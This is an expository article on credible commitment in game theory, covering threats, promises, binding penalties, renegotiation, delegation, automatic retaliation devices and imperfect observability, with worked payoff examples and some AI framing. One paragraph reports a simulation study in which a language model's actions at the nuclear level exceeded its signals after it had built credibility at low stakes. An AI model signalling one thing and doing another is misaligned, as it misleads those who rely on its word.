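# Credible commitment in strategic interaction: what it requires and how AI systems and developers could achieve it

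## What makes a threat or promise credible

A credible commitment is a step that gives others reason to believe an agent will do what it said it would, even if by then it would rather not. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Economists, political scientists and military strategists use it to explain why some contracts, treaties and threats work while others fail, and AI researchers later took it up. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists three abilities that machine intelligence may change: making credible commitments, self-modification, and modeling other agents. Better commitment can help or harm. Enforceable contracts seem to have brought large gains from trade, as Clifton notes,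 but an extortionist also profits when the victim believes the threat.

Credibility is the degree to which others have reason to believe that an agent will do what it says. Myerson (2009) points out in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that a threat or promise often has value to its maker only because it influences someone else's choice. Once the other party has chosen, that value is gone, and the maker may have no reason to follow through.

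### An empty threat

A small game with numerical payoffs, similar to one that Clifton uses, illustrates the problem. One player, the threatener, demands something from another, the target, and threatens harm if the target refuses. The target either gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener makes the final move, either carrying out the threat or backing down. The payoffs measure how much each player values each outcome.

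| Outcome | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | 1 | −1 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −1 | −3 |

Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than backing down, because doing harm uses resources and may bring retaliation or legal action.

A strategy is a plan covering every situation in which a player might have to move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Myerson argues for relying on this concept because players could not all believe any other prediction. If they did, at least one of them would want to do something other than what it predicted.

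The threat game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In the first, the target refuses and the threatener backs down. Both get 0, and either would do worse by switching. In the second, the threatener plans to carry out the threat after any refusal, so the target gives in. Refusing would lower the target's payoff from −1 to −3, and the threatener already has its best result. This equilibrium depends on a plan that the threatener never has to act on and would not want to act on if the target refused.

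Backward induction starts from the last move and works back to the first, finding what the player at each point would choose. After a refusal, the threatener would get −1 for carrying out the threat and 0 for backing down, so it would back down, and the threat is empty. The target can work this out beforehand, so it expects −1 from giving in and 0 from refusing, and refuses.

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, that stays optimal for each player from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. In the threat game, the only such equilibrium is for the target to refuse and the threatener to back down. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965 while studying competition among a few firms rather than threats. He recalls in *Reinhard Selten*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Prize, that he had found one natural equilibrium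 among many in his model and needed a way to describe what set it apart. He did not expect other economists to cite the paper almost exclusively for that definition.

The threat is empty only if the target knows the threatener's payoffs. Suppose the target is unsure, and puts a probability *p* on the threatener carrying out the threat. Refusing then yields −3*p* on average and giving in yields −1, so the target does better to give in once *p* exceeds one third. A threat can therefore succeed even when the target thinks it probably won't be carried out, which is a good reason to treat credibility as a matter of degree. Very large threats can work on thin evidence because the probability needed to make the target give in falls as the harm grows relative to the demand.

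### Commitment, and how it differs from a warning

The threatener can do better by arranging in advance to lose some amount *f* if it backs down after a refusal. Backing down then yields −*f*, while carrying out the threat still yields −1. If *f* is greater than 1, the threatener would carry out the threat after a refusal. The target can see that refusing would leave it with −3, so it gives in, and the threatener gains 1 without incurring the penalty. If *f* is less than 1, the threatener would still back down, so the target would still refuse and the threatener would lose *f*.

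A commitment is an action taken now that makes a later action certain or more likely, by removing the alternatives or making them worse for the party that commits. The commitment device is whatever binds that party, such as a contract, machine, person, institution or program. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet not to pay more than a stated price. To renege is to fail to do what one committed to do.

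Schelling (1956) gave the idea its modern form in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In a 1993 recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling traces the thought to graduate school and to reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. Five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then supplied examples. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), which Myerson credits with pushing game theorists towards the problem Selten later formalised. Much of the field had followed John von Neumann in reducing games that unfold over time to a single round in which everyone picks a complete plan at once, and that simplification hides the moment at which a threatener would change its mind.

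A player can make a threat persuasive by accepting a penalty for not carrying it out. In one game in Schelling's 1960 book, one player needs a penalty of at least 4 to do this and the other needs at least 3. If the only penalty available lies between those figures, the player who needs 3 wins, because its opponent cannot subject itself to a large enough penalty. A threat also does not have to hurt the target more than the threatener. Slantchev (2014) also sets out to disprove this common belief in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. If carrying out the threat made the threatener lose 5 and the target only 2, a penalty above 5 would still make the target give in, since it would lose 1 by giving in and 2 by resisting.

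Some statements that sound like threats need no commitment behind them. A country that announces it will fight if invaded is usually describing what it would want to do anyway. Such an announcement is a warning, because the country is only telling the other side about incentives it already has. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* treats the national border as a rough dividing line. Threats to defend the homeland are credible even when unspoken, while threats to fight for somewhere abroad need support. A bare statement of intent doesn't provide that support. If the threatener in the game merely says "I will do it", the payoffs and the target's best reply stay the same.

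### Promises and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Slantchev defines a threat as a pledge to penalize the other side if it acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if it complies. Carrying out either is a burden, which the maker bears when a threat fails to change the other side's behavior or when a promise succeeds in doing so.

Schelling distinguishes threats from promises by who can release the maker from the commitment. The target of a threat should not be able to release the threatener, so the threatener typically makes the commitment to a third party. A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can insist on it or waive it. This is why the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, since nobody would lend to a firm beyond the reach of the courts. A kidnapper who has second thoughts would like to free the hostage, and the hostage would gladly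 promise silence, but they cannot rely on the courts to enforce that promise, and neither can find another way to make it binding.

The standard model of this problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For two rival states, cooperating might mean disarming and defecting might mean building up weapons. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

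| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a payoff 1 higher by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does: 3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. They need a believable promise to reach it. A threat cannot work because each player can guarantee 0 by defecting, so the other has nothing worse to threaten.

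Suppose the players move in turn, and the second promises to cooperate if the first does. Without a commitment, the promise fails by backward induction. Once the first player has cooperated, the second gets 3 by defecting and 2 by keeping its word, so it would defect. The first player foresees that cooperating would leave it with −1, so it defects too. A penalty above 1 for breaking the promise makes it credible, just as a penalty above 1 for backing down made the threat credible. The first player then needs no commitment. If the players move simultaneously, both must be able to commit, because if only one commits to cooperating, the other can get 3 by defecting.

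In practice a threat must often be paired with a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. Schelling's example is the spy whom the authorities want to come forward: a threat of relentless pursuit achieves nothing unless they also promise immunity to those who confess. The need for a promise is not visible in the threat game because the threatener there has no wish to harm a target that has given in. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, analyse extortion by a threatener that can commit neither to carrying out the threat after a refusal nor to holding back after payment. If doing the harm would leave the threatener worse off, it cannot extract any money, which matches the result above. If the threatener would gain from doing the harm, the victim will believe the threat but has reason to doubt that paying will prevent the harm. Whether the extortion succeeds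 then depends on whether the threatener can repeat the threat after being paid, since the prospect of another payment gives it some reason to hold back.

### Credibility and sincerity

A threat or promise is credible when others have reason to believe it, whether or not the speaker is sincere. Someone may fully intend to carry out a threat and convince no one, or may bluff and be believed. Schelling observes that a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, though bloodshot eyes don't prove intent. Schelling also describes a buyer who feels firmly resolved not to raise his offer, but only because he is sure the seller will yield. If the seller does yield, nobody else learns whether the resolve was real, and the buyer may not learn either.

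Language models have shown a similar gap. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put several of them in charge of opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. At low stakes, Claude did what it signalled, which built credibility. Once it escalated to the nuclear level, its actions consistently went further than its signals. An opponent relying on its earlier record would have had good reason to believe those signals and would have been wrong. GPT-5.2 had a different problem, because it backed away so regularly that opponents had reason to expect passivity. The simulations had no real stakes, but they illustrate how a record of honesty in small matters can mislead about large ones.

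Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to cause others to hold a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, or its genuine intentions. Leskelä uses a separate term, commitment mechanisms, for the usual notion of binding oneself. The broader definition covers cases that the usual one misses, such as an agent so easy to read that it never needs to bind itself. It also brings back the requirement of sincerity, which excludes successful bluffers because they give others a false model.

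The two notions give different results in the threat game. A perfectly readable threatener with the original payoffs has all the commitment ability that Leskelä's definition requires, but it gets 0 because the target can see that it will back down. Being understood helps an agent only if it is already disposed to act in the useful way, and binding is a way to change what it will do. Leskelä also concedes a gap in the broader definition. An agent could describe itself accurately but omit a process that it started earlier and that now runs separately. Requiring it to disclose everything relevant would not solve this, since even tiny differences in belief might matter.

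### Threats that people carry out anyway

People regularly carry out costly threats in single encounters, although subgame perfection predicts that no one will. The best-known evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. Yet responders often reject unfair offers, as *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes when introducing the game for tests on language models. Clifton points out that such a refusal is equivalent to carrying out the threat in the one-shot threat game. A responder who turns down $1 out of $10 gives up $1 to deprive the proposer of $9.

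Whether rejecting a low offer is irrational depends on what the payoffs include. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) treats rejection as rational once the responder's utility includes fairness or self-respect. Resentment then has the same effect as the penalty *f*. If accepting a bad offer feels worse than losing the dollar, the responder will reject it, and a proposer who knows this will offer more. This disposition is not a commitment in the strict sense, because no one has deliberately bound themselves, but it can make a threat just as credible.

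AI systems may or may not inherit such dispositions. Clifton notes that they lack evolved human signals such as visible anger, but thinks that training among other agents could produce similar habits, and that systems with people in the loop may keep the human ones. *Sparks of Rationality* induced emotions in language models and asked them to accept or reject a range of unfair splits. Like people, most of the models rejected more splits under induced sadness or disgust than in a neutral state. This is only weak support for credibility, because a rival might talk a model out of a refusal that depends on mood. Public disapproval seems a smaller obstacle. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged rejection by a language model acting on a person's behalf to be no less appropriate than rejection by a human.

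### Four capabilities

An agent that cannot count on such dispositions has to build credibility by binding itself. In the threat game, this means finding a penalty above 1 that it cannot later escape.

The other side must also be able to observe the commitment. A target that does not know about the penalty will refuse, as it would in the original game. The threatener will then carry out the threat and end with −1, when it could have had 0 by not committing. Whether others can observe an AI system's commitment may depend on how well they can interpret its workings.

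A commitment usually has to be conditional on what the other side does. If the threatener bound itself to do harm whether or not the target gave in, the target would gain nothing by giving in. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma binds itself to cooperate unconditionally, the other does better by defecting. Programs that can read each other's code can set such conditions unusually directly.

Finally, the threatener's penalty works only if it is in place and known to the target before the target decides. A target that has already bound itself to refuse can no longer respond to any penalty. If the threatener commits as well, the payoffs are −1 and −3, the worst result in the game for both.

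## Binding oneself: removed options, penalties and delegates

As in the threat game, a penalty makes a commitment credible only if it exceeds what the agent would gain by reneging. Schelling's example of a house buyer shows how to work out the amount. The buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's valuation, so announcing a $16,000 limit achieves nothing. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000.

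With the bet in place, buying at $17,000 would leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than walking away, rather than $3,000 better off. The seller can see this and settles for $16,000, as long as keeping the house is worth less than that. The buyer would be most tempted by a price barely above the limit, which would bring a gain of just under $4,000 without the bet, so any forfeit of at least $4,000 is enough. A forfeit of $3,000 could backfire, because the seller could hold out for almost $17,000, and the buyer would pay it, lose the bet and end up with almost nothing.

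Removing an option works like an unlimited penalty for choosing it. Schelling's examples include a small force of troops placed where it cannot escape, and a driver who speeds up until stopping is impossible, so the other driver has to yield. Slantchev's international relations lecture *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (2005) lists burning bridges and delegating as ways to reduce one's freedom of action.

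### Buying out the third party

The seller can get around the buyer's bet by offering the third party, say, $500 to cancel it, adding truthfully that the house will otherwise sell for $16,000. The third party does better to accept, because it collects the $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000. The buyer can then pay more without penalty, as before the bet. Undoing or changing a commitment later with the consent of whoever could enforce it is called renegotiation. Schelling concludes that most contractual commitments only move the bargaining to other people, in the hope that they will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede.

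The forfeit is what Schelling calls a transfer cost, because the buyer's loss would be the third party's gain. A sale at $18,000 is worth as much to the three together as it was before the bet, so if all three can negotiate, they can agree to share the proceeds. A real cost uses up something that no side payment can bring back. Schelling suggests spreading the bet over many people, so that reaching them all is too expensive. If the buyer bet with 100 people and the seller had to spend $50 to find and persuade each one, cancelling the bets would cost $5,000, while the seller could gain at most $4,000 from a higher price.

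A third party with a reputation to protect is also hard to buy out. Schelling imagines firms that specialise in holding such contracts and would lose their business if they ever renegotiated. Such a firm would turn down the $500 because accepting it would drive away future customers.

Later economists confirmed that renegotiation is a serious problem. In *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. Once the competitor enters, the firm and the workers may replace the contract with any other that both prefer. If everyone has the same information, the competitor can foresee this, and the contract does nothing to deter entry. If the firm or its workers have private information, a replacement is harder to agree on, so the contract can again deter entry to some extent.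 In *Commitment without reputation*, Gerratana and Kockesen (2015) extend the analysis to a broader class of games and work out which contracts survive when nobody can promise not to renegotiate.

Physical investment, such as building a factory, is a more durable commitment than a contract. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) points out that a firm can quickly undo a debt or pay contract if the other party agrees, but it cannot do the same with capital it has already invested.

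Contract design may also help. *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025) studies an employer and a risk-averse worker whose effort the employer cannot see. Linking pay to results motivates the worker but exposes them to risk. Once the worker has chosen how hard to work, both sides would gain from replacing the risky pay with a steadier wage, and a worker who expects this has less reason to try. Attar and colleagues designed contracts that deter this change by giving the parties extra private information. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain, could carry out the design without a trusted third party. However, the result concerns an employer and a worker, and an agent trying to commit against a rival may face different obstacles.

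### Delegates

A delegate is a human or artificial agent that has its own instructions or incentives and acts on behalf of the principal that sent it. An AI system that trains a successor would be a principal in this sense.

The simplest delegate has fixed instructions. In another version of the house purchase, Schelling imagines a board of directors that authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000. If the board cannot meet again for several months, the seller has nobody to bargain with. The US executive branch gains a similar advantage in foreign negotiations when it is bound by a law that Congress will not reconvene in time to change.

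A delegate may instead have incentives that differ from the principal's. Schelling's example is that a driver settling a claim out of court cannot threaten to sue as convincingly as an insurance company can, because the company needs to maintain its reputation for the next accident. He also observed that extortionists employ thugs or sadists, who will carry out a failed threat when their employer might not. The economist John Vickers quotes this remark at the start of *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985), which applies the idea to business.

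In Vickers's example, a monopoly's owner who cares only about profit earns more by hiring a manager who cares about something else. Another firm is deciding whether to enter the market. Suppose the monopoly earns 10 if that firm stays out, 4 if the two share the market and 1 if they fight a price war. The entrant earns 3 from sharing and loses 2 in a price war. An owner who ran the monopoly would share the market after entry, so the entrant would come in and the owner would earn 4. A manager whose pay depends on market share would fight, so the entrant would stay out and the owner would earn 10.

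Renegotiation could undermine this arrangement too. If the entrant came in anyway, ending the price war would be worth 3 to the owner, who could offer the manager part of that to stop fighting. The manager's contract would not deter an entrant who expected such a deal. A manager who enjoys the fight for its own sake may be harder to buy off.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, ask what happens when competing owners all use managers strategically. In their basic model, two firms make the same product. Each owner first tells a manager to maximise a mixture of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. The managers learn each other's contracts and then choose how much to produce. If *p* is the price, *c* the cost of making one unit and *q* the firm's output, the manager maximises

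α(*p* − *c*)*q* + (1 − α)*pq* = (*p* − α*c*)*q*.

A manager with α below 1 therefore behaves as if each unit cost less than it does, and produces more. The table applies their formulas to a market where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to produce.

| What the managers maximise | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit (α = 1) | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
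| Only firm 1 adds a sales incentive (α = 0.625) | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| Both add a sales incentive (α = 0.7) | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |

When only firm 1 uses the incentive, its owner acts as a Stackelberg leader, a player who visibly fixes an action first, so that the other must respond to it. Firm 2's manager knows that firm 1 will produce a lot and cuts output from 20 to 15. If both owners use the incentive, both earn less than if neither did. But neither wants to drop it alone, because an owner who went back to α = 1 while the other stayed at 0.7 would earn even less, 256. The owners face much the same problem as players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although their customers benefit from the lower price.

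The sales incentive depends on how firms compete. When firms sell somewhat different products and set prices rather than quantities, Fershtman and Judd find that owners reward managers for keeping sales low. Each owner wants the rival to see that its manager will charge a high price, because the rival's manager will then charge more too. Both owners gain at their customers' expense. With many firms, the distortion of managers' incentives fades.

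Fershtman and Judd assume that the owners do not know in advance what the market will be like. If they did, they could simply order a fixed quantity and would not need the manager to choose output. Unlike a manager with fixed orders, one with unusual incentives can still adjust output when demand or costs change. Delegation through incentives can therefore preserve some of the flexibility that other forms of commitment give up.

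Evidence that owners set pay this way is weak. Chopin tested the predictions of such a model in *Executive compensation in oligopolies* and failed to confirm them. The effects of profits and sales on pay varied considerably across firms and industries. Owners have many other reasons for choosing a pay scheme, and a rival that cannot see the contract has no reason to respond to it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

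National leaders can rarely make a bet that a court would enforce against them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways they can make a threat more convincing. Leaders tie their hands when they create audience costs, which their own public will impose if they back down. They sink costs when they take a step that is expensive up front, such as mobilising troops.

Martin (2010) explains in *International Institutions* that tying hands is a form of commitment, while sinking costs is a form of signalling. In the threat game, if the threatener spends 0.5 beforehand, its payoffs after a refusal fall from 0 to −0.5 for backing down and from −1 to −1.5 for carrying out the threat, so backing down is still better by 1. An audience cost, like the penalty in that game, lowers only the payoff from backing down. Money spent beforehand can still persuade a target that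 is unsure about the threatener's payoffs, provided that only a threatener who cares a great deal about the issue would have spent so much.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either method, and they carry out the threat if challenged.

Mobilisation has features of both categories. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observes that it costs money whatever happens, but also raises the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible, so a rival who sees troops mobilise can't be sure that a fight will follow. Fearon's finding that leaders do not bluff therefore seems to depend on modelling the two kinds of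 cost separately.

### Automatic devices

Carrying out some threats would harm the threatener so much that no ordinary penalty for backing down would make them credible. During the Cold War, NATO's doctrine of massive retaliation threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear strikes if it invaded Western Europe. Slantchev recounts that the French did not believe the United States would risk nuclear war for the sake of Paris, and eventually built their own nuclear weapons. One response to such doubts is to take the decision away from anyone who might not follow through.

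Modest versions of this are common, and they work by removing a person's power to give in to a threat. Schelling mentions bank vaults with time locks and trucks with signs saying the driver does not control the alarm. Police officers with numbered tickets that they cannot erase can write down the licence number before speaking to the driver, who then has nothing to gain by threatening them.

The Soviet Union applied the idea to nuclear war with Perimeter, a system better known in the West as Dead Hand, which entered service in the 1980s. It was meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts it was only partly automatic. Once the leadership had activated it, the system monitored for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, a small crew in a protected bunker could order the launch.

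An automatic device can go off by mistake, and nobody may be able to stop it. Suppose the maker of a threat gains 1 if it works and loses 100 if it is carried out. If the device goes off by accident with probability *q* even though the other side has complied, the maker's average payoff is (1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 1 − 101*q*. The device is worth having only if *q* is below about 1 in 100. Leaving the final decision to a crew lowers the risk of an accident but brings back some of the doubt about whether anyone would retaliate.

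Schelling calls a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility" if the other side cannot see and understand it. The Soviet government nevertheless kept its Perimeter retaliation system secret, so the system could not deter a first strike, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. The secret system still had some use, because leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow an attack have less reason to launch at the first warning, which may be false.

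A device also needs a clear trigger. Schelling warns that if the terms of a threat leave room for judgment, both sides will want to interpret them leniently when the time comes, because neither wants the punishment to happen. In 1950 the American agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies and smaller ones to countries without them. The plan was not convincing because the agency had not fixed the basic allotments, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had adjusted them. A precise trigger may have to be somewhat arbitrary, such as carrying a weapon rather than using one. Precision makes the threat more credible but increases the chance of punishing someone who meant no harm.

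### Partial commitment

Most people who announce a firm demand can still back down if they accept a penalty. A union leader who settles for less than the amount promised to members may lose the job, and a president who backs down may lose votes. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) studies how such penalties affect the division of a fixed sum, building on a 1996 model by the economist Abhinay Muthoo. In Muthoo's model, a bargainer's share rises with the penalty for each additional unit conceded.

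In Dutta's model, two players each announce what share of a sum they want. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each player either sticks to the demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, they get nothing. A player who accepts less incurs a penalty of *k* for each unit conceded. With *k* = 1 for both players, each can get anything from one third to two thirds of the sum. If player 1's *k* rises to 2, player 1's share lies between one half and three quarters. As both penalties become very large, only one division remains possible, and it matches the ratio of the penalties, so a player whose penalty is twice the other's would get two thirds.

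An example shows why a player cannot demand nearly everything. Suppose *k* = 1 for both players and player 1 demands 0.75. Player 2 could accept 0.25, but can do better by demanding 0.55. The demands then exceed the whole by 0.30, so whoever concedes incurs a penalty of 0.30. Player 2 would end up with 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 by conceding, and so will stick to the demand. Player 1 would get 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 by conceding, which is better than nothing. Player 1 therefore concedes, and player 2 gets 0.55. A greedy demand leaves the other side so little that conceding would be worse than getting nothing, which strengthens the other side's commitment.

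Even a commitment that will probably fail can affect the result. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, a buyer and a seller each try to commit to a price, knowing that the attempt will bind them only with a small probability. Each can see that the other has tried to commit, but not whether the attempt worked. If their prices are incompatible, anyone whose attempt failed can insist or compromise. Insisting means losing the sale if the other side really cannot move. In equilibrium both ask for slightly more than the other is offering, and they usually meet in between.

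As both sides' chances of being bound shrink towards zero, the price approaches a limit that depends on the relative size of those chances. If the two sides are equally likely to be bound and equally good at haggling, they reach the price that maximises the product of their gains from trade. If instead neither side minds risk and the seller is three times as likely as the buyer to be bound, the seller gets three quarters of the gains, even if both probabilities are tiny. Tatur also lets the penalty for backing down vary. As long as the penalty is sometimes high enough to rule out backing down, its size has little further effect, and bargaining power depends on how often an attempt to commit succeeds.

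These results depend on how the bargaining proceeds. In a 1999 model by the economist Shinsuke Kambe, players who might be stubborn can hold out against each other over time. Tatur notes that making one player three times as likely to be stubborn does not change the division in this model once both probabilities become very small.

Tatur opens with the Greek debt negotiations of 2015. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras said there was no chance that his government would back down on pensions and labour rules. In July he signed a preliminary agreement for an €86 billion rescue that crossed almost all of his "red lines". Few observers had expected him to keep to them. Tatur's model explains why a leader might draw such lines anyway, but we can't tell from the episode whether drawing them got Greece better terms.

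### When the power to commit helps

An agent that can commit to any strategy, when the other side cannot, does at least as well as it would without that power. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a version of this for two-player games in which one player commits first and the other then chooses a best reply. The leader's range of equilibrium payoffs is at least as good as in the game where both move at once, even if a mediator could help the players coordinate in the simultaneous game by giving each a private recommendation.

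The result holds only if the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, which chooses between actions with fixed probabilities. Committing first to a single action can leave the leader much worse off. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock will lose, while one who commits to playing each option with probability one third does as well as without committing.

Mixed commitments can also do better than any fixed action. For example, an inspector must decide whether to inspect a firm, and the firm must decide whether to cheat. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell.

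| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −6, −4 |
| **Do not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

If they choose at the same time, neither can settle on a single action. In the only equilibrium, the inspector inspects one time in five, the firm cheats one time in five, and the inspector gets −2 on average. If the inspector committed to inspecting every time, the firm would comply and the inspector would get −1. The inspector would do better still by committing to inspect slightly more than one time in five. Cheating would then give the firm slightly less than 0 on average, so it would comply, and the inspector would get about −0.2.

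The advantage is less secure when others can commit too, as the example of the owners with sales-minded managers shows. Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions do not hold with three or more players. The ability to make promises can even hurt the person who has it. Schelling notes that a secret ballot prevents voters from selling their votes, because they cannot prove how they voted, but it also protects them from coercion.

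The inspector also has to keep the commitment. Once the firm has decided to comply, each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and achieves nothing on that occasion, so the inspector would rather not inspect. The firm may find it hard to notice if the inspector visits less often than promised, because a visit on one particular day is consistent with inspecting either one time in five or one time in ten. At the lower rate, the firm would do better to cheat.

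## Letting the rival see the commitment

The firm in the inspection example has to judge from what it can see whether the inspector is keeping the commitment. A commitment can't influence other parties if they can't see it, and many commitments can be seen only imperfectly.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, measured how much the quality of observation matters. Their game has a leader and a follower, and resembles a market in which two firms each choose between two levels of output. Each player chooses S, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, the economist who analysed this kind of leadership in 1934, or C, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, whose model has both firms choose at once. S means high output for the leader and low output for the follower. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

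| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader earns 1.60 more from C than from S, whatever the follower does. The follower earns 1.60 more by matching the leader's choice. So if they choose at the same time, both play C and the leader gets 3.20.

Now suppose the leader moves first and the follower sees the move. The follower replies to S with S, which gives the leader 4.80, and to C with C, which gives the leader 3.20. The leader therefore plays S and gains 1.60 from being seen to go first, while the follower's payoff falls from 4.80 to 2.40. If the leader had bound itself to S secretly, the follower would still expect C and play C, and the leader would get only 1.60, half of what it could have had without committing.

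### A signal that can be wrong

In most real cases, the follower observes the leader's move imperfectly. Suppose the follower sees a signal, S or C, that is wrong with a small probability ε. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the leader's advantage in pure-strategy equilibria, where neither player randomizes.

In the only pure equilibrium, both players choose C, just as they would if they chose at the same time. The follower in a pure equilibrium is certain of the leader's move, and correct, so it treats any signal that contradicts this belief as a mistake. If the follower is certain of S, it plays S whatever the signal. The leader would then rather play C, for 6.40 instead of 4.80, so there is no pure equilibrium in which the leader plays S. If the follower is certain of C, it plays C whatever the signal, and the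 leader can do no better than C.

Bagwell's result depends on the follower noticing a very small loss and acting on it. If the follower believed its signals, a leader facing 1% noise would earn about 4.77 from S and 3.23 from C, so it would commit to S. The follower would then lose 1.60 marks each time it acted on a false signal, an average of less than 0.02 marks per round.

### Committing most of the time

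Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the advantage disappears only if one ignores mixed strategies. The noisy game also has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader usually plays S, and this equilibrium approaches the leader's preferred outcome as the noise vanishes.

To find it, let the leader play S with probability *x*. The follower always plays S after an S signal, and after a C signal it plays S with probability *y*. A C signal can arise in two ways: the leader played C and the signal is right, with probability (1 − *x*)(1 − ε), or the leader played S and the signal is wrong, with probability *x*ε. A wrong guess costs the follower 1.60 in both cases, so it is willing to randomize only if the two are equally likely:

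*x*ε = (1 − *x*)(1 − ε), which gives *x* = 1 − ε.

The leader must also be willing to randomize. Playing S costs it 1.60, and getting the reply S rather than C is worth 3.20, so playing S must raise the chance of that reply by exactly one half. The chance is 1 − ε + ε*y* if the leader plays S and ε + (1 − ε)*y* if it plays C. Setting the difference equal to one half gives

(1 − 2ε)(1 − *y*) = ½, or *y* = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

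With 1% noise, the leader commits 99% of the time, the follower overrides a C signal 49% of the time, and the leader earns 4.78 on average. With 10% noise, the leader commits 90% of the time and earns 4.60. This equilibrium depends on the leader occasionally not committing, which gives the follower a reason to keep watching the signal.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example, which has the same structure as Huck and Müller's game. The high-commitment equilibrium exists whenever the signal is right at least 75% of the time. At 75% accuracy, the leader in Huck and Müller's game would still earn 4.00, compared with 3.20 without commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in games with more players, small noise leaves at least one noise-free outcome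 approximately intact, except for special combinations of payoffs.

Noise therefore leaves the two-player game with three equilibria: Bagwell's, the one that favours the leader, and one in which the leader plays S only with probability ε. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of equilibrium selection to argue that rational players would settle on the one that favours the leader.

Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, reached a conclusion less favourable to the leader. They studied where large groups of players end up when they adjust their strategies over time by learning or imitation. Without noise, the no-commitment outcome is weakly protected, because when every leader plays C, S never comes up and a follower loses nothing by planning to answer it with S. With noise, followers sometimes see a false S signal, and those who believe it get a lower payoff.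 Always playing C is then strictly the best plan for a follower, and groups that start near this outcome stay there.

Under almost all the adjustment processes that Oechssler and Schlag studied, play can settle on the outcome without commitment, however small the noise. Where finite groups of players imitate or respond to each other and occasionally experiment at random, this is the only long-run outcome once the group has more than 1/ε players, where ε is the noise level. At 1% noise, that threshold is 100 players. Some processes make the leader's equilibrium stable as well. Only one process clearly favours the leader. In it, players continually switch to the best reply against the exact current mix of strategies, and Oechssler and Schlag consider it unrealistic that players would know that mix. The published version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler,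 2000), keeps this conclusion.

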